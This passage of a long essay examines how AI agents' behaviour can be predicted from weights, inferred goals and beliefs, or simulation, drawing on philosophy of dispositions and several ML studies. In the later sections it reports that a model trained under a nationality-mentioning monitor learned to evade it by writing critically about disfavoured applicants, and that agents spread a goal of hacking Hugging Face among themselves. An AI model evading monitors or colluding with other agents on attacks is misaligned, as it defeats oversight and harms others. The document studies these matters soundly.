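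David Armstrong held that a disposition is identical to its basis. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction of his argument, fragility is by definition whatever property plays a certain causal role, roughly making things break when struck. In a given glass, some feature of the microstructure plays that role, so that feature is the glass's fragility. Armstrong thought the identity was contingent, since a different structure might have played that role.

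In *Three theses about dispositions*, Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982) agree that every disposition has a causal basis but argue that the two are distinct. One reason is that some things are fragile because of an irregular atomic structure and others because of weak bonds between molecules, and fragility can't be identical to both. Prior later developed the view that fragility is a second-order property, the property of having *some* structure that leads to breaking.

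Networks are a good case for this argument because reordering A's hidden units changes its weights but not its policy. If heading for the food were identical to A's original ten weights, the reordered network would have a different disposition, and no experiment on its behaviour could detect the difference. A defender of Armstrong could retreat to Stephen Mumford's position, which identifies each *instance* of a disposition with an instance of its basis. A's food-seeking would then be A's weights, and the reordered network's food-seeking would be its own weights.

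If a disposition is distinct from its basis, and a glass's microstructure is enough to cause the breaking, then its fragility seems to cause nothing. Prior and colleagues accept that dispositions are causally impotent, but Lewis would rather avoid this conclusion. He leans towards Prior's side but suggests that the glass's having that microstructure and its having the second-order property are a single event. The breaking then has only one cause, and fragility still has a causal role.

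On either view, someone who calculates from the weights leaves out no cause within the network. This also holds for agents that act at random, because Prior and colleagues extend their claim about causal bases to irreducibly probabilistic dispositions. If A's outputs were probabilities, its weights would be the basis of, for example, a 70% chance of stepping right instead of a certain step. On Armstrong's view, anyone who has written down the weights has written down the disposition, perhaps without recognising it. On Prior's view, that person has written down only one of its possible bases, and would need the second-order property to say what A and the reordered network have in common. I think the views differ only in how they describe the calculation, since neither adds a fact that would change the prediction for a single agent.

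### What a complete table leaves out

Suppose the corridor has fifteen places, and we write down what A does for every pair of different positions of agent and food. The table has 210 rows, half of them "right" and half "left". It lists every immediate behavioural disposition A has in this corridor, meaning every disposition about the next action on a given observation. (For an agent with memory, each row would have to contain the whole history of observations.) If a philosopher insists that prediction requires dispositions of this kind, the table already contains them.

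For most agents, such a table would be as impossible to write out as Block's list of conversations. The weights are a much shorter description of the same dispositions, and we can compute any row from them. The remaining dispute is therefore about even shorter summaries, such as "it heads for the food", which covers all 210 rows and many steps instead of one.

That summary is not an extra fact, because anyone who has the table and knows how the corridor works can check it. A reaches the food from all 210 starting arrangements, provided the food stays where it is, and B reaches it from the 105 with the food on the right. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman have proposed that a thing is disposed to do something in a type of situation if it would do it in a suitable proportion of the possible cases. This allows one thing to be *more* disposed than another.

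The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is difficult to say how much weight each case should get, especially when there are infinitely many. This is a practical problem for a learned agent. B is perfectly disposed to reach the food if we count only the cases in its training, where the food was always on the right, but it succeeds half the time over the whole corridor. The quality of a goal-like summary therefore depends on which cases we choose to count. The full table requires no such choice, because it gives B's response in each case.

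### Beliefs and desires in language agents

Whether a summary of this kind counts as a belief or a desire depends on what beliefs and desires are. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compare the main theories of these states to find out whether things can go well or badly for an AI system. Their chief example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant consists of a language model and a file of English sentences recording its observations, plans and goals. One inhabitant, whose file gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like. Their answers shaped the party.

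Interpretationists such as Davidson and Dennett hold that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour can suitably be interpreted as rational in light of them. The party-planner easily qualifies, since little besides such attitudes unifies its many conversations. On this theory, the attitudes need not correspond to any particular part of the system. Someone could calculate every conversation from the weights and files without looking for a desire, and an interpreter could still correctly attribute one to the party-planner.

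Dispositionalists hold that attitudes such as belief and desire are sets of dispositions. Robert Stalnaker defines each of these two in terms of the other. A person who desires an outcome tends to act in ways that would produce it if their beliefs were true, and a person who believes something tends to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if it were true. If attitudes are only dispositions to act, a predictor that gets all of those dispositions right has already captured the attitudes, though it may not group the dispositions into named beliefs and desires. Many dispositionalists also include tendencies to form other mental states, which a table of actions would omit but a record of the network's activations might reveal. Eric Schwitzgebel adds tendencies to have conscious experiences. By his standard, a system without experiences is at most a borderline believer, but that doesn't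 matter if the aim is only to predict its actions.

Representationalists require an internal state that represents what the agent believes or wants and has the right effects on its behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that Smallville's inhabitants meet this requirement too, because the sentences in their files have meanings and directly influence what they do. If an agent has such states, any correct step-by-step calculation of its behaviour must include them, because they help cause that behaviour, but the person calculating need not recognise them as beliefs or desires.

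The Smallville case also suggests that an agent's goals may not be found in its weights alone. All the inhabitants used the same language model, with the same weights, but only one began with a party to plan. The weights supplied the general disposition to act on whatever goals the file contained. A sentence in a file is not enough for a desire either, because if the line about the party had not affected the model's output, it would have lacked the causal role that representationalists require. A game-playing agent whose goals come entirely from training has no such file, so a representationalist has to look for its goals inside the network.

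### Attitudes in weights and activations

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) sets out a programme for working out an AI system's propositional attitudes from its structure, weights, activations and history, together with relevant facts about its environment. A propositional attitude is an attitude, such as belief or desire, to a proposition, such as that it is hot outside. The long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of the system's most important attitudes. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move.

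Such a log needs more than a list of the concepts active in a network. The concepts *kill* and *humans* occur in both "kill humans" and "don't kill humans", and an agent that believes a war has started differs greatly from one that wants a war. Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from standing ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. A network would hold active attitudes in its activations and standing ones in its weights. To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, he allows "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat could have when it registers 60 degrees and aims at 70.

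Chalmers uses two kinds of principle to decide what an internal state represents, one about the information the state carries and one about how the system uses it. In network A, the first hidden unit is active exactly when the food is on the right, and it pushes the agent to the right. Both kinds of principle suggest that the unit represents food on the right. Network B's first hidden unit also pushes its agent to the right, but its activation is 1 whatever the input, so it carries no information about food.

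The two principles conflict in the altered version of A that always walks away from the food. Its first hidden unit is active when the food is on the *left* and pushes the agent to the right. We can describe this agent as knowing where the food is and wanting to avoid it, or as wanting the food and always being wrong about where it is. Dennett's rule of attributing mostly true beliefs favours the first description, but both give the same step in every situation. We can also calculate that step from the ten weights without deciding what the agent believes.

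Predicting from an attitude can also be less accurate than predicting from the weights. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers altered a middle layer of the language model GPT-J so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as we would expect if its belief had changed. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". In Ryle's terms, the edit changed some tracks of the belief and left others alone. Someone who predicted that last answer from the belief would get it wrong, but would get it right by running the altered weights.

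Chalmers's main argument for looking for attitudes is that people can hardly understand an agent without knowing its goals and its model of the world. That is a good reason for a human overseer to want a thought log, but it doesn't show that a predictor must find attitudes, particularly if the predictor is another network whose answers don't need to be explained to anyone. Whether such a network ends up using something like a goal anyway has to be tested by experiment.

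### Three questions for any predictor

We can ask the following about any method of predicting an agent:

1. Was it given the agent's goals?
2. Did it form a variable that tracks them?
3. Does removing that variable harm its predictions?

A researcher can give a prediction method the agent's goals openly, for example by stating that the agent seeks food, or less obviously, by training the method on labels that sort agents by what they pursue. If the method then succeeds, we learn little about whether it could have predicted the agent's actions without that information.

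A variable that tracks goals is a quantity inside the predictor that changes when the agent's goal changes, but not when only irrelevant details change, such as the order of the hidden units. To look for one, we need a range of agents with different goals. Multiplying out a single network's weights by hand involves no such variable. A predictor trained on thousands of networks might form one, since it would greatly reduce the computation it needs.

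Finding the variable shows only that the predictor has the information, which it might never use. So we have to remove the variable and compare the damage with the damage from removing something unrelated of similar size. Even then, a lack of damage doesn't prove that the predictor makes no use of the information, because it may hold the same information elsewhere. The choice of test cases also matters. Suppose a predictor has learned from the weights of many corridor networks, some like A and some like B, and has a variable that distinguishes the food-seekers from the rest. When the food is on the right, all the networks go right, so erasing the variable may do no harm. When the food is on the left, a predictor that relied on the variable could no longer predict which networks will turn round.

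## Predicting from goals and beliefs inferred from behaviour

The most direct way to predict an agent from its goals does not use its weights. An observer infers what the agent wants and believes from a record of its actions, then uses the intentional stance to predict what it will do in a new situation. Because this method models the agent's goals, we can't learn from its successes whether a predictor could work without such a model. Its failures are more useful here because they show how much a record of behaviour leaves undetermined.

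### From actions to a goal

Researchers call the first half of this procedure inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which scores each action in each state, and searches for a policy that earns a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed actions and searches for a reward function that explains them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) notes that a reward function is usually a much shorter description of a task than the policy, and that it carries over better to new environments.

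Suppose an office robot chooses each morning between two rooms, one with a coffee machine and one with a tea machine, and an observer wants to know which drink it is after. The observer needs to assume something about how the robot's goal affects its actions. A common assumption is that the agent is noisily rational, meaning that it chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to the action's value. If the room with the drink it wants has value 2 and the other room has value 0, a robot that wants coffee picks the coffee room with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%. Each visit to the coffee room then multiplies the odds that it wants coffee by e², or about 7.4. If the odds started even, three visits in a row bring them to about 400 to 1.

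If someone then moves the coffee machine upstairs, predicting from a tally of past routes would send the robot to the old room, while predicting from its inferred goal would send it upstairs, provided it knows about the move.

The inference goes wrong if the robot makes the same mistake every day. Suppose it wants tea, but its map swaps the two rooms. After it visits the coffee room three times in a row, the observer is 400 to 1 sure that it wants coffee, and has no sign of the error until someone corrects the map. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's errors are often systematic in this way, and that repeated errors mislead any method that assumes errors are random.

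### Preferences or mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann examine whether the observer could infer the agent's errors along with its preferences. They describe an agent by a pair (p, R), where R is its reward function and p, the planner, turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. A pair fits the agent if p(R) = π, where π is the agent's actual policy. To make the inference as easy as possible, they assume that the observer already knows π and the environment completely.

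Even so, every reward function R is compatible with the agent's policy π, because a planner p that ignores its input and always returns π gives p(R) = π. A chess program that loses every game may have the goal of winning and pursue it badly, or have the goal of losing and pursue it well, and watching more games will not show which.

Scientists usually deal with a surplus of explanations by preferring the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function, and find that it doesn't help. Some absurd pairs are among the simplest that fit:

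- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that takes whichever action earns most at once, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes whichever action earns *least* at once, with a reward of −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else

A short program can build any of these from π. No pair that fits can be much simpler than π, because applying the pair's planner to its reward function produces π. A sensible account of a person probably needs a longer program, since it also has to state the size of each of the person's biases. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the influence was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account would have to include many such details.

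Simplicity can't distinguish a sensible account of an agent's goals from the opposite account either. If a planner p and reward function R fit the behaviour, so do −R and a planner that reverses the sign of the reward before planning. The two programs are almost equally long, but they describe agents with opposite goals.

These results assume a programming language in which basic operations, such as flipping a sign, take only a few symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible accounts are complex, and argue for this mainly from examples.

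The observer in this argument can already predict everything the agent does, because it knows the policy. The result therefore limits what anyone can learn about *preferences*, and it affects prediction only when something changes the planner but not the preferences. If an engineer gives the losing chess program ten times as long to think, a program whose goal is to win should improve, and one whose goal is to lose should lose even faster. We can't tell from past games which will happen, but the engineer can find out by running the program with the extra time.

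Inferring preferences from behaviour requires assumptions that behaviour alone can't establish, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, since we often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Dennett's rules, which attribute mostly true beliefs and a few ordinary desires, are assumptions of this kind. They suit a hungry mouse better than a trained network, because we can't assume that a network has ordinary desires.

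### Known goals, unknown beliefs

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how far an agent's behaviour in one environment determines its decisions in another. They simplify the problem by assuming that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise and is uncertain only about its beliefs.

A structural causal model represents the environment using observed and hidden variables. A function computes each observed variable from some of the others, with no circular dependencies, and the hidden variables follow a probability distribution. To represent an intervention that sets a variable Z to 1, we replace the function that computes Z with the constant 1 and leave everything else unchanged. The result can differ from what we observe in cases where Z happened to be 1, because whatever made Z equal to 1 in those cases may also have affected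 the outcome.

Bellot and colleagues represent the agent's decision-making with a causal model and make no claim about how the agent works inside. A belief is any probability that follows from the agent's model, and the agent takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. To connect the model with the data, they assume that the agent is *grounded* in its original environment, meaning that, for every decision, its model assigns the same probabilities to everything observable as the environment does. This assumption is reasonable if the agent has learned there by trial and error.

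An agent is *weakly predictable* after a shift if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because some alternative beats it in every internal model that fits the data. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out every decision but one.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. The outcome Y is 1 if things go well for the patient and 0 otherwise, and the agent tries to maximise the average of Y. A blood-pressure variable Z also affects Y. Patients come in five equally common types, which neither the agent nor the observer can see. The hospital now wants to use the AI on people who take a second drug that fixes Z at 1. The table gives the outcome of treatment 0, then of treatment 1, for each type.

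| Hidden type | Z without the second drug | Outcomes on record (0, 1) | Z set to 1, first model (0, 1) | Z set to 1, second model (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both internal models match the recorded outcomes exactly, so an agent with either model prefers treatment 1 in the original hospital. With the second drug, the first model gives expected utilities of 0.2 for treatment 0 and 0.8 for treatment 1, so the agent still prefers treatment 1. The second model gives 0.8 and 0.4, so the agent switches to treatment 0. The models agree about types 1 and 4, whose Z was 1 anyway. They differ over types 2, 3 and 5 because nobody has seen those patients with Z at 1, and more records from the same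 hospital wouldn't help tell the models apart.

### When a record is enough

The first theorem in Bellot and colleagues says exactly when the record does rule out a decision. Suppose the agent knows some context c about the patient, such as age, and an intervention sets Z to z. Write P(z; d) for the probability that Z has the value z without the intervention when the agent takes decision d, and E for an average. Utilities run from 0 to 1. The lowest and highest expected utilities that an agent fitting the data could assign to a decision d are

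lowest(d) = E[Y | c, z; d] · P(c, z; d) / ( P(c, z; d) + 1 − P(z; d) )

highest(d) = ( E[Y | c, z; d] · P(c, z; d) + 1 − P(z; d) ) / ( P(c, z; d) + 1 − P(z; d) )

The observer can rule out a decision e if and only if lowest(d) > highest(e) for some other decision d. If one decision beats all the others in this way, the agent is strongly predictable.

The term 1 − P(z; d) is the share of cases in which Z had some other value. The record doesn't show how those cases would have turned out with Z at z, so the lowest figure comes from counting them all as failures and the highest from counting them all as successes. When the agent has no context, both denominators equal 1. In the medical example, the figure for treatment 1 ranges from 0.4 to 1, and the figure for treatment 0 from 0.2 to 0.8. The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If Z had been 1 for more than two-thirds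 of patients in the original hospital, with the same success rates among them, the lowest figure for treatment 1 would have exceeded the highest for treatment 0, and the observer could have predicted the choice with certainty.

This calculation does not depend on how often the agent chose each treatment. The agent must have tried both so that the observer can see the results, but those results are facts about patients. They are evidence about the agent's beliefs only because of the grounding assumption.

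If the agent is grounded in several environments, each with different interventions, the ranges become narrower. If the observer and the agent know that something about Z will change but not what, no record can rule out any decision. Partial information about the change can help, but it may still not be enough. In one version of the example, the new hospital's patients are older and 90% of them have Z at 1, rather than 40%, and the bounds still don't exclude either treatment. Some beliefs can't be inferred from any record, such as whether the agent thinks a decision would have turned out equally well for the same person in a different social group, which is a common test of fairness.

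All of this depends on the observer knowing the agent's utility. Suppose the agent has instead come to maximise some measure of its own, and that when Y is 1, this measure also indicates health at least 90% of the time. The lower bound on treatment 1's advantage over treatment 0 then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the bound falls to −1, the lowest possible value. Someone who had watched the CoinRun agent only in training was in a similar position, since its goal was not to reach the coins.

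These limits apply when a predictor has only behavioural data. Anyone who has the agent's weights could run it on the details of a patient on the second drug and see what it chooses.

### Reading beliefs from choices

A record of the points at which an agent switches from one choice to another can reveal much more. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that choose well under many different interventions. The observer again knows the agent's utility.

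Suppose treatment A works only on patients with some hidden condition, curing a share a of them, and treatment B works only on patients without it, curing a share b. An experimenter controls the probability α that a patient has the condition, and tells the agent α. An agent that maximises cures should switch from B to A when αa = (1 − α)b. If it switches at α = 0.25, it must believe A is three times as effective as B, whether or not that is true. By repeating this with many interventions, the experimenter can reconstruct every part of the agent's causal model that affects its utility. The reconstruction is approximate if the agent's choices are only nearly optimal.

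The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't alter the variables on which its utility depends, so it doesn't cover decisions with long chains of consequences. Few agents in use will face so many announced interventions, though someone with a copy of the weights could stage them. Levine adds that one can't infer both the goal and the world model from behaviour without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same problem with inferring both goals and planning errors.

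### A network that learned to model agents

In all of these methods, a person supplies the formula that predicts actions from wants and beliefs. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) instead trained a neural network, the ToMnet, to predict other agents' behaviour and let it learn which differences between the agents mattered. "Theory of mind" is what psychologists call our ability to represent what others want and believe.

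ToMnet received all the positions and actions of agents moving around small grids containing walls and coloured objects, but never their weights, reward functions or policies. For each test, it received some past episodes of one unfamiliar agent, then predicted what that agent would do in a new grid, including its next action, the objects it would consume and the squares it would visit. One part of the network condensed the past episodes into a short list of numbers, a second summarised the current episode so far, and a third used both to make the predictions.

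The researchers began with agents that moved at random, each with its own fixed probabilities of going up, down, left or right or staying put. After training on 1,000 such agents, the ToMnet made predictions close to the best that probability theory allows. It did worse when the test agents came from a population that behaved either more randomly or less randomly than the one it had trained on, so distribution shift can affect predictors as well as agents.

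Later experiments used agents that planned routes to the objects they preferred, and agents trained by reinforcement learning. The ToMnet learned to infer a planning agent's preferences from a few episodes of its behaviour. When the trained agents could see only part of the grid, the ToMnet's predictions took into account that they could have false beliefs about the rest. It also passed a version of the Sally-Anne test, in which a child must realise that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she doesn't know that Anne has moved it.

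A network trained to predict behaviour had thus come to distinguish agents by what they sought. The researchers didn't give it the agents' goals directly, but they did train it to predict which objects an agent would consume, and in such a simple world that is close to a label for the goal. They also trained it with the agents' beliefs as targets before it output those beliefs explicitly. The ToMnet certainly used its list of numbers, since past episodes could influence its predictions only through that list. That doesn't prove it relied on the goal in particular, because the list could contain anything useful about the agent. The researchers had also deliberately filled their populations with agents whose goals differed, so that information about an agent's goal would help predict its behaviour.

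The agents in these grids had five actions and a few objects as possible goals, whereas language models can produce almost any text. By 2026, researchers had turned to whether inferred beliefs could predict language models' behaviour as well.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number, inferred from some of a language model's answers about a case, predicts its other answers about the same case. They used nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, and three kinds of question:

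- Does this patient have chronic kidney disease?
- Is this player a werewolf? (Werewolf is a party game with secret roles, and the model reads a transcript of the game so far.)
- Which of two versions of a social-science experiment will produce the higher average result?

Each kind had 500 cases, and each case required 16 outputs: one numerical probability, two judgements on five-point scales, and thirteen yes-or-no decisions.

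Twelve of the decisions were the same four choices in three different wordings. For example, in one wording the model had to recommend screening if the probability of disease was at least 1/3. In another, it could take a bet that won 2 points if the patient was ill and lost 1 otherwise. In the last, a missed case counted as twice as bad as a needless test. All three call for the same answer. The bet is worth taking when 2z > 1 − z, where z is the probability of disease, which simplifies to z > 1/3.

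Smolin and Wilder treat z as the model's degree of belief, which nobody observes directly. For each decision they fitted the formula

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), where logit(x) = ln( x / (1 − x) ).

They required β to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. With α = 5.5 and β = 4, for example, the chance of "yes" is about 4% at z = 0.1, 50% at z = 0.2 and 89% at z = 0.3. Some such restriction is essential because, if the formula could take any shape, a single number with enough decimal places could encode all sixteen answers, and calling that number a belief would mean nothing.

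After fitting the formulas on some of the cases, they tested them on new ones. They inferred z from the three probability judgements and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions.

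A harder test used a wording and a subject that were both absent from the fitting. The best models remained highly predictable, with about 60 to 80% of the variation accounted for, while predictions for less capable models became much less accurate. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. The probability at which weaker models acted also tended to change with the wording, and was often higher for accepting a bet than for making the equivalent decision. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

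I think this is good evidence that a belief can summarise how a capable model will decide, at least on questions with two possible answers. But the test is less demanding than prediction usually is, because the observer has to question the model about a patient before predicting its other answers about that patient. The prompts also usually state what the model should aim for, so its goals are hardly in doubt. Smolin and Wilder say the next step is to try the approach beyond one-off decisions.

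### Role-play and changing beliefs

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) are less hopeful in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. To test methods of detecting deception, they need examples in which a language model is definitely trying to deceive someone, and to label those examples they have to know what the model believes and wants. They define a belief much as Dennett does, by whether attributing it helps to predict behaviour. Beliefs, desires and actions are then linked, so that someone who knows two of the three can often work out the third.

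Animals mostly want to feed, flee, fight and mate, so we can usually take their desires for granted and use their actions as a guide to their beliefs. Nobody has a comparable list of desires for language models. Smith and colleagues compare the claim that a model wants to reduce its training loss (the measure of error that training lowers) to the claim that an animal wants to maximise its inclusive genetic fitness. Fitness may explain how the animal came to be as it is, but the animal doesn't think about it.

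The beliefs are also unusually easy to change. Smith and colleagues told Gemini, in the standing instructions that precede a conversation, that it was Qwen, a different company's model. It was very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim through ordinary questioning, though strong contrary evidence could work. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. The researchers conclude that the plain statement probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. Someone who assumed its beliefs had stayed the same would have classified its claim to be Qwen as a lie.

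In other cases the model seems to be playing a role. One test prompt casts it as a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House after a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely replied that it was, and surrounded its answer with novelistic descriptions of its rigid posture and steady gaze. When the researchers asked what job the person who wrote such prompts most likely had, it often guessed AI safety researcher, though the question itself may have prompted that guess. If the model takes the scene as fiction, its answer to the President is weak evidence about what it would tell a real user.

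A further difficulty is that when a person contradicts themselves, we can look at what they do, but a chatbot only produces text. Agents that use tools provide better evidence, though it can still be ambiguous. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, reinforcement learning rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. Nobody could tell from the summaries alone whether it had planned to fool the monitor or had only acquired a habit of writing harshly about certain people. If someone removed the monitor, a model that had planned to fool it might start to mention nationality, while one with only the habit would carry on as before.

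These findings are compatible with those of Smolin and Wilder, who kept the case fixed, usually stated the aim and gave the model no reason to mislead anyone. In such a context, a capable model's answers are consistent enough to reveal a belief. Smith and colleagues are concerned with applying a belief inferred in one context to another, which is necessary for predicting behaviour in a new situation.

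An experiment by Smolin and Wilder suggests how quickly a model's beliefs can diverge between runs. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in a model's answers to a single case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Each model's weights and the case stayed the same, so the difference came from the random choice of words in the reasoning. Evidence from one piece of reasoning still helped to predict decisions made after another, but usually less than evidence from the same piece did.

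An agent can also acquire a new goal while it is running. Levine reports that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and that they got it from another AI agent, not from any human. A goal inferred from one of these agents' earlier behaviour would have been out of date as soon as the other agent's message arrived. Nobody could have predicted the message from the agent's weights either, but someone who had them could have tested how a copy of the agent responded to similar messages.

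## Running the agent in a simulated world

Someone who has the agent's weights doesn't need to infer anything from its past behaviour. They can copy the agent, put the copy in simulated surroundings and watch what it does. Each round of the simulation has four steps:

1. The copy receives the agent's current observation, along with anything the agent carries over from earlier rounds, such as stored activations or notes in a file.
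2. The copy computes an action from its weights, just as the agent would.
3. A world model takes the current state and this action and computes the next state.
4. The copy receives an observation of the new state, and the next round begins.

After five rounds, the predictor has a forecast of the next five actions and can see whether a particular event happened. If the policy or the surroundings involve chance, a single rollout shows only one possible future, so the predictor runs many and counts how often the event happens. An event that happens in 10 of 100 rollouts has a probability of about 10%, with a standard error of three percentage points.

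With this method, the predictor doesn't need to know what the agent's goal is or whether it has one, though the copy may well pursue one, since it is the same network. A copy of the CoinRun agent would have run on to the end of a simulated level with the coin moved, as the real agent did, but the predictor would still have had to think of moving the coin.

What the method does need is a world model, and an error there can ruin the forecast even though the copy is perfect.

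### How one error spreads

Suppose network A is at position 3 in the corridor and the food is at 7. The world model is correct except that it shows the food at 4 whenever the agent is at 5. The simulated agent steps right twice, sees the food at 4 and steps left. It then sees the food at 7 again and steps right, and it keeps moving between 4 and 5 forever. The real agent eats on its fourth step. The simulated agent responded correctly to every observation, but from the third step on it was responding to a different situation from the real agent's.

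Some errors affect forecasts less. If the world model instead moves the agent two places on its first step, the simulated agent reaches the food in three steps rather than four. The forecast that it will eat within ten steps is still right, because A heads for the food from wherever it is. Having a goal can therefore make an agent's simulated behaviour more robust to errors, at least for predicting events. Errors in the world model can't change a forecast of network B's actions, because B goes right whatever it observes. But an error about where its steps take it can still make a forecast wrong about when, or whether, it reaches the food.

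We can estimate how quickly a forecast decays. If each round has a chance e of an error that changes the later actions, a rollout of L rounds avoids all such errors with probability

(1 − e)^L.

If e is 2%, the formula gives 90% for five rounds, 36% for fifty and less than 2% for two hundred. It assumes that e stays constant and that errors are independent. In practice, one error can make the next more likely, because it may put the copy in a state that was in neither the copy's training data nor the world model's.

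### Simulation compared with reading a plan

Chung and colleagues compared simulation with giving the predictor the agent's inner state, their term for the calculations the agent has just made to choose its current action. If the agent plans ahead, its inner state includes a plan.

They used Sokoban for the test, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to finish. They trained agents with four algorithms, for 25 million steps each.

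| Agent | How it chooses a move | Inner state given to the predictor | Also simulated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Searches through possible moves in a learned world model, using a procedure its designers wrote | The sequence of moves its search visited most | No |
| Thinker | Tries out moves in a learned world model, in a way it learned for itself | All the sequences it tried, with a summary of the search | No |
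| DRC | Has no world model or search procedure, but plays better with more computation, as a planner would | Activations of its recurrent layers | Yes |
| IMPALA | Has no world model or search procedure and shows no sign of planning | Activations of its last convolutional layer | Yes |

The predictor was a separate neural network, which Chung and colleagues trained on up to 50,000 recorded steps of an agent's play and tested on 10,000 others. It had to predict the agent's next five actions, and an answer counted as correct only if all five were right. For event prediction, the researchers painted a random empty tile blue, which didn't affect the game, and the network had to predict whether the agent would stand on that tile within five steps.

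The predictor got all five of the following actions right 40% of the time when it saw only the current state of the game and the move MuZero had just chosen. When it also saw MuZero's plan, it got all five right 87% of the time. If the five actions were equally hard to predict and the errors independent, accuracy for each action would have risen from about 83% to 97%. MuZero searches again at every step, so it may depart from the plan.

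Thinker's plans helped about as much as MuZero's. The activations of DRC and IMPALA moderately improved predictions of actions, but Chung and colleagues did not establish whether this was because the activations contained plans or just a more convenient description of the game. Other researchers have since looked for plans inside DRC agents. The activations didn't help predict visits to the blue tile, probably because the tile had no effect on reward and the agents could ignore it. The planners' plans did help predict these visits, because their world models had been trained to reproduce the whole picture, including the tile.

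The researchers ran DRC and IMPALA for five steps in a learned world model. One rollout was enough because the agents always took their most probable action and the world model was deterministic. The researchers gave the whole rollout to the predictor instead of using the simulated actions as the forecast, so the predictor could learn to correct for the world model's usual mistakes. With these rollouts, predictions of both actions and events were better for DRC and IMPALA than for the planners with their plans. The world model was very close to the real game, so the simulated agents behaved almost exactly as the real ones did.

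They didn't simulate MuZero or Thinker, because a planner would also have to plan inside the simulation. On the fifth simulated step it would plan another five steps ahead, so the world model would need to be accurate for ten steps instead of five.

### When the world model is poor

Chung and colleagues then made the world model worse in three ways. They cut the number of channels in its main layers to a quarter. They kept its full size but replaced the agent's action with "do nothing" a quarter of the time, which a deterministic world model can't represent. Finally, they displayed the agent's character up to one step away from its true position.

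The simulated pictures show what went wrong. The small world model let the character push a box through a wall, and the blue tile disappeared. With the random pauses, the character faded as its position became uncertain. It vanished with the misleading display.

Action predictions generally lost more accuracy with simulation than with plan reading. Chung and colleagues suggest that an agent in a bad simulation meets states it never saw in training and behaves as it never would in the real game. A plan can remain informative even when the predicted pictures are wrong, because MuZero's search depends more on good reward estimates than on accurate pictures. For predicting events, each approach sometimes did better. If the world model no longer shows the blue tile, knowing the agent's next moves may not be enough to tell whether it will stand on it.

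This comparison can't fully separate the effect of the method from the effect of the agent, because the researchers tested simulation only on DRC and IMPALA, and plan reading only on MuZero and Thinker. The tests with degraded world models used only one trained agent of each kind, and all four agents played badly when the display was misleading. The results come from one game and a horizon of five steps, and nobody seems to have published a replication.

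Neither approach gave the predictor the agents' goals. But MuZero's plan comes from a search that favours moves with high predicted reward, so a goal had already shaped the information the predictor received. The fall from 87% to 40% without the plan shows how useful that information was, but not that the predictor had a variable that tracked the agent's goal. Such a variable would have been of little use, since every agent was trained on the same task. Simulation did even better for two agents with no explicit plan to read, so a predictor with a good enough world model doesn't need an explicit plan.

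### Robots in generated video

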